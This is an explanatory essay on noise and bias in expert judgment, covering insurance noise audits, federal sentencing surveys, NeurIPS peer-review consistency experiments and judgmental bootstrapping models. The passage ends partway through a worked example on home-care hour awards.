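# Trading Noise for Bias When Algorithms Replace Human Judgment

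## What are noise and bias, and how much do expert judgments vary?

Courts, insurers, hospitals and scientific conferences depend on people who judge one case at a time. Two people given the same case often reach different judgments, and one person given the same case twice may do so too. This unwanted variation is called noise. Bias is an average error in one direction, either over all cases or over one kind of case. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy professor Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the two terms in their 2021 book *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment*.

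The distinction between noise and bias matters to any organisation considering handing its judgments to an algorithm, whether a simple scoring formula or a trained model. A fixed formula returns the same answer whenever it receives the same facts, so it has no noise. It may well be biased, though, and if so it repeats the bias in every similar case. Whether trading noise for bias is worthwhile depends partly on how much noise the human judges had, and partly on how noise and bias add up.

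### How the two errors add up

On a University of Chicago podcast, Sunstein gave the example of a bathroom scale that reads five pounds too heavy every morning, which makes it biased but consistent. A scale that shows a different number each time the same person steps on it is noisy, even if the readings average out to the right weight.

Statisticians usually measure total error by squaring each error and averaging the squares. Squaring stops overestimates and underestimates from cancelling, and it makes one large error count for more than several small ones. On this measure the two faults combine in a simple way:

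mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias here is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the judgments, roughly their typical distance from their own average. The equation follows from writing each error as the average error plus its deviation from that average. Squaring this sum gives the square of each part plus a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because the deviations sum to zero, so the average squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared.

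Suppose that the right premium for an insurance policy is $1,000, and that four underwriters (the employees who price risks) quote $900, $1,000, $1,200 and $1,300. Their average is $1,100, so the bias is $100. The quotes differ from that average by $200, $100, $100 and $200. The squares of those differences average 25,000, and the noise is the square root of that, about $158. The quotes differ from the right premium by −$100, $0, $200 and $300. The squares of these errors average 35,000, which is the sum of the squared bias (10,000) and the squared noise (25,000). If the insurer replaced all four people with a formula that always quoted $1,100, the noise would be zero and the mean squared error would fall to 10,000. A formula that always quoted $1,200 would also have no noise, but its mean squared error would be 40,000, higher than the underwriters'. A noise-free formula has a lower mean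 squared error than the underwriters only if its bias is less than about $187.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein conclude that reducing noise is in principle as important as reducing bias. That holds for squared error, but not for every measure of harm. If a missed cancer does far more harm than a needless biopsy, a hospital needs to weight those errors differently, and noise and bias may then not count equally.

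### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Noise has several sources, and sentencing shows them clearly. Some judges are harsher than others across the board, and these differences in average severity are level noise. Pattern noise consists of differences in how judges respond to particular kinds of case: one judge may be ordinary on average but hard on fraud and easy on robbery, while a colleague down the corridor is the reverse. Occasion noise is variation in a single judge's verdicts on the same case at different times, because of mood, fatigue or anything else that has changed since. (The book files occasion noise under pattern noise. It is easier to keep them apart, since researchers need different studies to measure them.)

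Occasion noise is hard to measure because the same person has to judge the same case twice. Collins, in *Noise*, a blog post written while the book was still in preparation, cites pathologists who rated the severity of the same biopsies on two occasions. Their first and second ratings had a correlation of 0.63, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Software developers who estimated the work for the same project twice gave figures that differed by a median of 71%. Paul Rand, the host of the Chicago podcast, also mentioned a study of a million and a half judicial decisions in which judges were harsher in the days after the local football team lost. This is also evidence of occasion noise, but it is less direct because the defendants before and after the game were different people.

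Statistical bias differs from discrimination, which is unfair treatment of a social group. The scale that reads too heavy is biased but discriminates against nobody. If every judge on a bench gives members of one group longer sentences than their offences warrant, their sentencing is both biased in those cases and discriminatory. Discrimination can also show up as noise. *Noise* treats social prejudice as a kind of statistical bias, but *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a notice of the book in the *Michigan Law Review*, points out that if only some judges are harsh towards defendants of colour, their prejudice is part of the pattern noise. Its other example is caste discrimination in the United States, which tends to come from the minority of people who can recognise a person's caste. An organisation could therefore have a low average bias against a group and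 still employ several people who treat that group badly.

### The noise audit

To measure noise, an organisation can run a noise audit, in which several judges independently assess the same cases and the auditor measures how much their assessments differ. In one audit that Kahneman described to Freakonomics, a large insurance company wrote up some cases and had several dozen of its underwriters each set premiums for them. Kahneman also asked the company's executives how much they expected the premiums of two randomly chosen underwriters to differ.

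This procedure does not require anyone to know the right premium. Each quote is the sum of the right premium, the bias all the underwriters share, and the individual underwriter's departure from the shared view. Subtracting one quote from another for the same policy cancels both the right premium and the shared bias, leaving only the difference between the two departures. An audit can therefore measure inconsistency even in fields where the right answer becomes known years later or never, and as Collins puts it, two inconsistent decisions cannot both be right. But it cannot measure the shared bias.

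Kahneman and his colleagues expressed the result as a noise index, which is the difference between two judgments divided by their average. Commoncog's *How To Reduce Decision Noise* gives the example of two employees who value a case at $600 and $1,000. The values differ by $400 and average $800, so the index is 50%. The auditor repeats the calculation for every pair of judges and averages the results. The index is closely related to the noise in the error equation, but it is not the same quantity. If judgments follow a bell curve, the average gap between two of them is about 1.13 times the standard deviation.

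Kahneman and three co-authors reported results for two financial services firms in a *Harvard Business Review* article, which Collins summarises. At one firm, the index averaged 48% across six kinds of decision, ranging from 34% to 62%. At the other, it averaged 60% across four kinds, ranging from 46% to 70%. Executives had expected 5 to 10%, according to Commoncog, and experience did not seem to make employees less noisy.

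The insurance company's results were similar. *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021) reports a median difference of 55% between the insurer's underwriters and 43% between its claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out. With a 55% difference, one customer might be quoted $725 and another, with an identical risk, $1,275. Kahneman told Contagious that the company's executives had expected about 10%, roughly a fifth of the actual figure for underwriters. The median answer among 828 senior executives from various industries was also 10%. One executive at the insurer estimated that noise in underwriting cost it hundreds of millions of dollars a year, counting both the business lost to high quotes and the losses on underpriced contracts, but this is a single insider's estimate and deserves less weight than the audit.

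The accounts of these audits leave out the firms' names, and the figures come from the people who ran the audits. Outsiders have little way to check how hard the cases were, and an auditor who picks only difficult cases will find more noise than there is in a typical day's work. Research on judges and peer reviewers is easier to inspect.

### Judges who sentence the same offenders

*Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) describes the first national survey of US federal judges on this question. Interviewers visited 264 judges in late 1979 and asked each to sentence the same 16 hypothetical offenders. A card for each offender gave seven facts: the crime (bank robbery or fraud), the offender's age, criminal record and role, whether the offender pleaded guilty or went to trial, the sum involved, and either the use of a weapon or membership of a criminal organisation.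 The researchers balanced the combinations of facts so they could separate the influence of each. Judges could impose any mixture of prison, supervision and fine.

The average prison term was 84 months. Clancy and colleagues then divided up the variance of the sentences, using the answers of 208 judges:

| Source of variation | Prison time | Supervised time | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts of the case | 45% | 1% | 4% |
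| Judge's average severity (level noise) | 21% | 55% | 38% |
| Judge's response to particular facts (pattern noise) | 22.8% | 24.9% | 46.3% |
| Remainder | about 11% | about 19% | about 12% |

For prison time, level noise and pattern noise together explain about as much of the variation as the facts of the case do. The largest part of the pattern noise, 11.7 percentage points, came from disagreement about how much worse robbery is than fraud. For supervision and fines, the facts of the case hardly mattered. Each judge saw each case only once, so the survey could not measure occasion noise, and any occasion noise is included in the remainder.

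Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book *Noise* reports a gap of 3.5 years between the sentences of two randomly chosen judges, where the average sentence is seven years. That is roughly the same proportion as in the insurance audit.

The judges were sentencing cases described on cards, and Clancy and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as precise measures of disparity in real courts. Fuller files might have reduced their disagreement. Real sentences suggest smaller differences, at least in level noise. Anderson, Kling and Stith compared the average sentences of judges with comparable caseloads and found that two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87. After federal sentencing guidelines came into force, the difference fell to about 11%, or 3.9 months. The variance figures from the 1979 survey imply a much larger gap in average severity, around 40%. Thin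 case descriptions may explain some of the difference, and the mix of offences also differed. But averages over real caseloads also miss all the pattern noise, because a judge who is hard on fraud and easy on robbery can have an ordinary average.

Differences between judges' decision rates are a reliable measure of noise only if their caseloads are comparable. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* reports denial rates from 15.3% to 97.7% among the 17 judges of the San Francisco immigration court. Differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain the whole range, but they could explain some of it, and we can't tell how much from the raw rates. Studies that give every judge the same cases avoid this problem.

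### Two committees, one pile of papers

Machine-learning researchers have twice run an audit of this kind on their own peer review, using real submissions with real consequences. NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, accepts about a quarter of its submissions. In 2014 its programme chairs sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, later reported in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that 166 papers completed the process. Both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43.

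In 2021, the chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 882 papers and reviewers who did not know that a second committee existed. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 papers, or 23%, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35%.

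Most of the agreement behind the 23% disagreement rate was on papers that both committees rejected. An author whose paper was accepted has more reason to care about the share of one committee's acceptances that the other rejected. Beygelzimer and colleagues put this at 49.5% for 2014 and 50.6% for 2021, so about half the accepted papers would have been different with another committee. Random selection would have given 77%, so the committees agreed more than chance would produce, though probably less than most authors imagine. The 2014 figure is imprecise because it rests on about forty acceptances per committee. Cortes and Lawrence calculate that the true share of common acceptances could be anywhere from 38% to 64%. The 2021 experiment, with five times as many papers, gave almost the same result.

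Some of this disagreement was over borderline papers. When the 2021 chairs later showed committee leaders the other committee's reviews, 48% of the replies described the paper as borderline. The rate of split decisions drops from 23% to 16% if papers that a committee had marked as movable are counted as agreements. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite verdicts. The committees disagreed more when the choice was more selective. Of the papers that one committee picked for a talk or a special mention, 88.8% did not receive that distinction from the other.

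A flaw in the design may have increased disagreement between the committees. Authors knew that they had two sets of reviewers, and some replied only to the more favourable set. Beygelzimer and colleagues found 50 such papers, but the conference accepted only two of them, so the effect on the measured disagreement is probably small.

To find where the noise came from, Cortes and Lawrence also modelled each of about 6,000 review scores from 2014 as the sum of the paper's quality as all reviewers perceive it, the reviewer's general harshness, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The variances were 1.28 for common quality, 0.24 for harshness and 1.27 for personal opinion. Level noise, the variation in harshness, was therefore minor, and the conference already corrected for it by recalibrating scores. The remaining noise, a mixture of pattern and occasion noise, was about as large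 as the variation in common quality.

Noise of that size is enough to make two committees disagree on about half of the papers they accept. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, took two lists of scores with the same correlation as the real committees' scores and cut each list at the conference's acceptance rate. About 48% of one list's acceptances were missing from the other for 2014, and about 49% for 2021. Arbuzov calls this a weak test because the correlation comes from the committees' own scores. Still, it means we don't need to assume careless or hostile reviewers to explain the disagreement.

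### Is the variation really error?

These percentages all measure variation, but they measure noise only if the variation is unwanted, which is open to dispute. Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *(De)Noise*, accept that in some settings differences between people carry valuable information about their background knowledge, moral and political views, and experience. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* goes further and objects that the book's definition avoids the hard question of who decides which variation is unwanted. It is not obvious why a lenient judge should count as a source of noise when an average one does not.

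The sentencing survey partly supports this objection. Clancy and colleagues asked judges what they hoped to achieve with particular sentences. Judges looking at the same card named different goals, and a majority chose the same one in only three of the 16 cases. Judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets tended to give the longest terms, and those who hoped for rehabilitation the shortest. Among 116 judges who answered a fuller set of questions, factors with no direct bearing on any case accounted for about 40% of the variance in average prison terms. Most of these were views about what punishment is for and how well the system achieves it, along with political ideology and region. A good deal of what the audit counts as level noise is therefore disagreement about justice among people appointed to think about it. Sunstein recounts a related complaint from many judges about the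 sentencing guidelines, which is that a distant commission does not see the offender and the offence, as judges do.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein object only to unwanted variation in judgment. Kahneman said, as The Conversation reports, that diversity of opinion is often highly desirable and that "noise is the variability where you don't want it". Courts and insurers are supposed to be consistent. A criminal sentence, for example, should depend on the crime and not on which judge is free that day. Sunstein sees this as a matter of fairness, because defendants face a lottery when judges differ. In their book, the three consider seven objections to reducing noise, including its expense and the loss of individual discretion, and still conclude that it is "a worthy and even an urgent goal".

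They seem to be right about the lottery. Defendants do not choose their judges, so even when two judges disagree because they hold different, thoughtful philosophies of punishment, the sentence a defendant gets depends on luck. The argument from local knowledge is also weaker against an audit than it first appears, because everyone in an audit reads the same file and nobody has met the offender. A judge in a real courtroom may know something that the file omits, which is a good reason not to treat every difference between real sentences as noise. But that cannot explain why 208 judges disagreed about the same 16 cases. Experience might still lead one judge to read the same facts better than another. Where outcomes are available, researchers can test whether such personal departures reflect knowledge or chance, for instance with models fitted to a judge's own past decisions.

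The reply leaves open who sets the common standard. Clancy and colleagues favoured guidelines, but acknowledged that these would replace an order created by the judge with one created by a commission. If the commission's view of fraud is mistaken, the mistake affects everyone convicted of fraud. Uniformity is therefore much easier to justify for insurance premiums, where the firm has one goal and will eventually see the claims, than for sentencing or for judging the novelty of a research paper. Cortes and Lawrence measured how subjective their reviewers were and advised against removing the subjective element.

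### Agreement without accuracy

Even where everyone wants consistency, a good result on a noise audit doesn't show that the judgments are right, because judges may agree with one another and all be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that both choose papers by counting the references. The committees' decisions would match perfectly and the audit would find no noise, but the selection would be absurd. Detecting bias requires tests built for that purpose and a criterion, meaning an outcome or a trusted answer to score the judgments against.

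Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' quality scores for the 2014 papers with the best criterion they had, citations seven years later, which they acknowledge are a rough stand-in for quality. Among accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22, so reviewers were somewhat better at recognising weak work than at ranking strong work. More reviewers per paper would have made the two committees agree more often, but that alone would not have made their shared opinion a better guide to which papers other researchers would use.

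Cortes and Lawrence add that if a committee is going to make mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to vary. An unusual paper that one committee misunderstands then has a chance with the next, whereas papers of that type never get in if all reviewers share the same misconception.

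## Why does a model of a judge predict better than the judge?

When the outcomes of cases become known, psychologists can test whether a person's departures from their usual approach reflect knowledge or chance. They fit an equation to the person's judgments, use it to predict the outcomes, and compare its accuracy with the person's. The equation captures the usual approach but leaves out the departures. If the departures reflected more knowledge than chance, the equation should predict worse than the person, but in most studies it predicts slightly better.

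The procedure is called judgmental bootstrapping because judges seem to pull themselves up by their own bootstraps. (It is unrelated to bootstrapping in statistics, which is a method of resampling data.) In *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, Armstrong (2001) traces the idea to a 1923 article on corn judging by Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States.

### Fitting an equation to a judge

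Suppose a college wants a model of its admissions officer. It first records the cues, meaning the facts the officer sees about each applicant: say a test score, a grade average and a rating of the references. The officer gives each applicant an overall rating. A regression then finds the weights that reproduce those ratings as closely as possible:

predicted rating = a + b₁ × test score + b₂ × grades + b₃ × references

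For later applicants, the college enters the three cues and uses the predicted rating instead of asking the officer. Two applicants with the same cues always get the same rating.

The college can do this without knowing how any student turned out, because the regression predicts the officer's ratings, not the students' results. Armstrong recommends fitting the weights to real outcomes when good outcome data exist, and bootstrapping only when they don't. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, had in mind a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who rates callers' risk by telephone and only occasionally learns what happened to them. But researchers need outcomes to test whether the model beats the psychologist, so the evidence for bootstrapping comes from tasks where someone could have fitted a model to the outcomes instead.

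The claim is that, for many clinical decisions, a linear equation predicts a judge's verdicts about as well as the judge's consistency allows. This doesn't require that the officer actually add up weighted scores.

### The lens model equation

To work out when the model should win, Goldberg used an equation from the lens model, a framework that goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. In this framework a person perceives the criterion only through cues, as if through a lens. Researchers run two regressions on the same cues, one to predict the judge's verdicts and one to predict the criterion. The judge's validity, which is the correlation between verdicts and criterion, then breaks down as follows:

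rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

- rₐ is the judge's validity.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the criterion and the best linear combination of the cues. It measures how predictable the outcome is from those cues.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the linear model of those verdicts. Researchers usually read it as the judge's consistency.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It is high if the judge weights the cues roughly as they deserve.
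- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge picks up something valid that a linear equation misses, such as a combination of symptoms or a fact that is not among the cues.

The derivation of the equation starts by rescaling the verdicts and the criterion so that each has a standard deviation of 1. Each regression then splits its variable into a fitted part, with standard deviation R, and a remainder, with standard deviation √(1 − R²). The remainders are uncorrelated with the cues, and therefore with both fitted parts. The correlation between verdicts and criterion is therefore the covariance of the two fitted parts, G·Rₑ·Rₛ, plus the covariance of the two remainders, which is the term with C.

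The model of the judge issues only the fitted part of the verdicts. Its covariance with the criterion is G·Rₑ·Rₛ, and dividing by its own standard deviation, Rₛ, gives a validity of G·Rₑ. Subtracting the judge's validity gives the model's advantage:

advantage = G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

The term with G measures how much the model gains by applying the judge's weights every time, and the term with C measures how much it loses by discarding knowledge that the linear equation cannot express. If Rₛ is 1, the judge and the model give identical verdicts, so the model has no advantage. If the cues predict the criterion perfectly, the judge has nothing to add, and a model of any inconsistent judge with some validity will predict better than the judge.

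Rₛ is an imperfect measure of noise, however. A judge who applied a complicated rule identically every time would have no occasion noise but would still have an Rₛ below 1. When a model predicts better than the judge, the parts of the judge's thinking it leaves out were, on balance, making the predictions worse, but some of those parts may have been a mistaken rule rather than random variation.

### Twenty-nine clinicians and 861 patients

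Goldberg tested the equation on data the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from seven American hospitals and clinics. The cues were 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, for 861 psychiatric patients. About half the patients had been diagnosed with psychosis and the rest with neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated every patient from least to most psychotic using only the scores. The task should have favoured people over linear equations, because clinicians believed the pattern of the scores mattered more than their sum.

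| | Typical clinician | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Match of weights (G) | .68 | .72 |
| Predictability of diagnosis (Rₑ) | .46 | .46 |
| Consistency (Rₛ) | .77 | .89 |
| Unmodelled knowledge (C) | .08 | .13 |
| Validity of the judgments | .28 | .35 |
| Validity of the model | .31 | .33 |

The typical model's validity of .31 is G times Rₑ, or .68 × .46. Consistency raised the model's validity by .68 × .46 × .23, or about .07, and the loss of unmodelled knowledge lowered it by about .05. The difference is close to the measured advantage of .03. Of the 29 models, 25 had a higher validity than the clinician they copied, and no clinician beat the model by a sizable margin.

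When Goldberg averaged the 29 ratings of each patient and modelled the average, the model predicted slightly worse than the average itself, with a validity of .33 against .35. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, since one clinician's bad day or odd opinion affects only a twenty-ninth of the result. Greater consistency therefore raised the model's validity by less than .04. Averaging also preserved some of the clinicians' valid insights, because they shared them, and discarding these lowered the model's validity by about .05.

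The clinicians' average judgment also predicted better than the typical single model, .35 to .31. Pooling several judges may therefore reduce noise more than modelling one of them, but every judge then has to assess every case. Goldberg suggested modelling the average as a compromise that takes less work.

A model can look good because its builder tested it on the cases used to fit it. Goldberg checked for this by fitting each model on some patients and comparing it with the clinician on the others. Models fitted on half the patients still predicted better than the clinician in 86% of the comparisons, and models fitted on a tenth of the patients (about 86) did so in 72%.

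The gain was small compared with what better weights would have achieved. A regression fitted to the actual diagnoses reached .46 on new patients. Removing a typical clinician's inconsistency closed about a sixth of the gap between .28 and .46. Goldberg also found no relationship between clinicians' consistency (Rₛ) and their accuracy.

### Random weights work nearly as well

The early explanation for these results was that the model captures a judge's expertise and leaves out the lapses. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a test of this idea. If it is right, a model with weights taken from an expert should work better than one with random weights, because both are perfectly consistent and differ only in their weights.

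Dawes and Bernard Corrigan put the cues on a common scale and set the direction of each one by common sense, so that better test scores, for instance, always counted in an applicant's favour. They drew the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each of five tasks. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. These are the average validities:

| Task | Judge | Judge's model | Random weights | Equal weights | Optimal weights |
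|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Graduate grades, predicted by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Graduate grades, predicted by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Faculty ratings, predicted by an admissions committee | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .54 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | .97 |

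Random weights did about as well as the weights in the judges' models in Goldberg's task and the Illinois one, clearly better in two others, and worse only for the ellipses. Equal weights beat the judges' models in all five. The experimenters had calculated the ellipses' values by multiplying features together, which a linear equation cannot reproduce exactly, but adding the features with equal weights still gave a correlation of .97 with those values.

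Weights matter so little because sums of the same cues tend to resemble one another. Take two uncorrelated cues, X and Y, each with a variance of 1. The scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y reverse the weights but still correlate at .80, because their covariance is 4 and each has a variance of 5. The correlation is usually even higher if the cues are positively correlated. The scores no longer resemble each other if a weight has the wrong sign. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that a forecaster only needs to pick the right variables and "then know how to add".

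On this evidence, experts contribute mainly by choosing the cues, measuring them and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Their sense of how much weight to give each cue adds little, at least in tasks like these.

In *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, Yu and Kuncel (2020) extended the test to 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. The criterion was a supervisor's later rating of the person's performance. The simulations combined the seven ratings using random positive weights. One version used the same weights for all candidates, and another drew new weights for each.

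| Method | Company A (231 candidates) | Company B, 1980–88 (195) | Company B, 1989–99 (421) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's overall rating | .17 | .16 | .13 |
| New random weights for each candidate | .09 | .16 | .12 |
| Same random weights for everyone | .18 | .34 | .24 |
| Equal weights | .19 | .33 | .22 |
| Optimal weights | .25 | .40 | .30 |

Keeping one arbitrary set of weights roughly doubled the validity compared with changing them for every candidate. Consistent random weights beat the experts in 77% of the simulations at Company A and in all of them in both samples from Company B. (The optimal weights are a ceiling, since Yu and Kuncel fitted and tested them on the same candidates.)

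Poor but consistent weights cannot explain the Company B results. The worst of the 10,000 consistent sets of weights had a validity of .20 in the earlier sample and .15 in the later one, and the experts did worse than that in both. They must have changed their weights from case to case, differed from one another, counted some strengths as weaknesses, or let other impressions interfere. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, because each assessor saw too few candidates for their judgments to be analysed individually.

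Yu and Kuncel report that experts beat the changing weights in 91.5% of simulations for the earlier Company B sample, which is puzzling because both averaged .16. The comparison between experts and consistent weights does not depend on this figure.

### How often the model wins

Reviews of the wider literature agree that models of judges tend to predict better than the judges themselves. According to Armstrong, Colin Camerer concluded in 1981 that bootstrapping should improve judgment under "almost any realistic task conditions". In eight of the 11 comparisons Armstrong counted, the model predicted better than the judge. It did worse in one and equally well in two.

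*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) is the largest collection, a working paper covering 259 tasks from five decades of research. (The published version, from 2008, counts 249.) The average validity was .55 for judges and .64 for their models. But most of these tasks took place in laboratories, and novices performed 200 of them. The model's average advantage was .11 over novices and only .01 over experts, who took part in 27 tasks. Experts also had much more of the knowledge that a linear model discards, with an average C of .17 against .03 for novices. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' validity as G times Rₑ, and they caution that only tests on new cases can establish it.

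They also found that the model's advantage was larger when the outcome was predictable, the judge was inconsistent and the cues were largely independent of one another. It was smaller when judges had to work out the cues for themselves instead of receiving them as numbers, perhaps because much of the skill lies in reading the cues.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies that gave judges feedback, reasoning that people at work seldom get any. Across 52 tasks, the model's average advantage over the judge was .07. It was .12 for novices and .03 for experts, with a confidence interval for experts from −.07 to .10. When they corrected for measurement error in a subset of the tasks, the average rose to .23 and experts appeared to benefit more than novices. It is fairly safe to say that modelling helps on average, but how much it helps an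 experienced professional is uncertain.

Kaufmann and Wittmann count 42 of the 52 tasks in the model's favour. The individual results in their tables are less one-sided, with 35 positive, six zero to two decimal places and 11 negative. The largest losses, between .14 and .19, came when clinicians and students estimated people's IQ from inkblot tests. Those models had ten cues and only 30 profiles to learn from, so the estimates are unreliable. Models also did worse than polygraph examiners (by .06) and managers choosing life insurance salespeople (by .08). Weather forecasters and their models tied on all four temperature and rainfall tasks. Karelaia and Hogarth describe these forecasts as incredibly accurate, which would leave a model little noise to remove.

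A model can also lose to its judge because of how the modeller prepares the cues. Dawes describes a study by Robert Libby in which 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and their models 72%. Goldberg then noticed that several of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. When he rescaled those ratios and refitted the models, 72% of the models beat their loan officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

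### Errors that a correlation does not register

Most of these studies score judges by correlation, and a correlation does not change when every score shifts by the same amount. Suppose three patients stay in hospital for 2, 4 and 6 days. One doctor predicts 3, 5 and 7 days, and another predicts 12, 14 and 16. Both sets of predictions have a correlation of 1 with the real stays, although the first doctor is wrong by one day each time and the second by ten.

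We therefore cannot tell from the studies whether the judges were uniformly harsh or lenient, or whether replacing them with models helped with this. It probably would not, because an ordinary regression with a constant term has the same average prediction as the verdicts used to fit it. If a judge's sentences are a year too long on average, the model's sentences for those cases will also be a year too long on average. Mean squared error is the sum of bias² and noise², and bootstrapping reduces only the noise.

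Goldberg's design removed this kind of error before the analysis began. The clinicians had to spread their ratings over 11 steps in fixed proportions, so none of them could rate too many patients as psychotic. This fairly tested how well they ranked patients, but a hospital also has to choose a cutoff for diagnosing psychosis.

Dawes defends correlation by arguing that most social choices are comparative. A graduate school with a fixed number of places wants the best applicants, so it makes no difference if the committee underrates everybody equally. This is a good defence for admissions and most hiring, but it fails for prison terms, insurance premiums and drug doses, where the number itself matters.

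Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem in *Improving out-of-population prediction* by measuring error in degrees Fahrenheit. They studied predictions for a new population, where an organisation has no outcomes from which to build a model. In a preregistered experiment, 1,440 people in the United States estimated the average high temperature in each month for three cities: one American, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere and one in the southern. Randomly chosen participants could first look at the temperature curve of a large American city of their choice. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's 12 estimates for a city and used the curve in place of the estimates.

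Without help, participants were wrong by 16.1 degrees on average, and modelling them reduced this by 0.75 degrees. When they had an American city's curve for comparison, they were wrong by 12.7 degrees, and modelling them reduced this by 0.63. Modelling left about 95% of the error in both cases, while access to the American curve reduced the error by 3.4 degrees, several times as much as modelling did. Most of the benefit of modelling came in the southern hemisphere, where the task was hardest, and there was no clear benefit for American cities.

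These participants were not experts, and a curve through 12 estimates is a simple model, but the experiment illustrates why the gain can be so small. Someone who forgets that July is winter in Sydney will reverse the seasons in their estimates, and smoothing those estimates won't correct the error.

### Mistaken weights and broken legs

A model of a judge also reproduces the judge's errors about particular cues. In the corn study behind Wallace's article, experts rated 500 ears of corn and largely agreed with one another. Armstrong reports that a model of a typical expert matched the ratings closely but had only a small correlation with the actual yield, because the experts gave too much weight to the length of the ear. In another of Armstrong's examples, 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. Patients' suspiciousness had a correlation of .49 with the predictions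 but −.03 with actual assaults. A model of these psychiatrists would also rate suspicious patients as more dangerous, and would do so more consistently than they did.

Pathologists assessed biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, and according to Dawes, their overall ratings of severity had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. Kaufmann and Wittmann put the advantage of modelling the pathologists at −.01, so making their judgments consistent did not help. But the features the pathologists had recorded did predict survival once a researcher fitted the weights to the survival times. The pathologists had recorded useful information but combined it badly, and a model of their ratings combined it no better.

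In the lens model equation, consistency makes predictions worse when G is negative, meaning that the judge's weights point the wrong way overall. Armstrong gives the example of academic reviewers who are prejudiced against surprising findings. The best hope for a researcher who submits such a finding is that the reviewers are inconsistent.

Using several judges does not necessarily solve this. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, whom Goldberg quotes, warned in 1965 that if judges share misconceptions, a model of them will also weight the information wrongly. The warning applies to any model of human verdicts, including reward models that AI developers train on people's ratings. Copying a single judge also applies one person's peculiarities to everybody. But the weights in a linear model are visible, so anyone with outcome data can compare them with the evidence and correct them.

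A linear model also misses rare facts that ought to decide a case. These are called broken-leg cues, after Meehl's example of a formula that predicts someone will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. Yu and Kuncel accept that experts can notice such facts, but give two reasons why this rarely helps their overall accuracy much. Decisive facts are uncommon, and people tend to see them where they don't exist, because a warning sign makes a compelling story. The assessors in their study may well have known more about the candidates than the seven ratings, but they still predicted worse than a simple sum.

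This argument is strong for averages but weaker where one missed case can do great harm, because a correlation over hundreds of patients hardly changes when a doctor saves one of them by overruling the formula. In practice, it is hard to let people overrule the formula for facts like a broken leg but not for hunches. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor gave up a formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors, even though he knew of no clinician who had ever done better.

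## When does a consistent, biased rule do more harm than varied human judgment?

A model fitted to a judge's past judgments usually predicts outcomes slightly better than the judge does, but it repeats the judge's average error in every case. Whether an organisation gains by replacing its people with such a model depends on how large that error is, how noisy their judgments were, and what the organisation counts as harm.

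A local authority employs assessors who visit people needing around 40 hours of help at home a week and decide how many hours each will get. (Arkansas and Australia have both handed decisions of this kind to algorithms, but the numbers here come from neither.) The error of an award is the hours awarded minus the hours the client needs. The assessors' average error is −2 hours, which is their common bias. Assessors also differ from one another, with a standard deviation of 6 hours, and one assessor's awards to the same client vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 8. The 6 covers level and pattern noise, and the 8 is occasion noise. If these sources of error are independent, their variances add up:

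mean squared error = 2² + 6² + 8² = 4 + 36 + 64 = 104

The noise as a whole has a variance of 100, and therefore a standard deviation of 10 hours.

### Copying one assessor

Suppose the authority replaces its assessors with a model of one of them that reproduces everything stable about that person's judgments and drops the day-to-day variation. The chosen assessor is 6 hours stricter than average with every client. About one assessor in six would be at least that strict if their differences follow a bell curve. The model awards every client 8 hours too few, 2 because of the common bias and 6 because of this assessor's strictness, so its mean squared error is 64.

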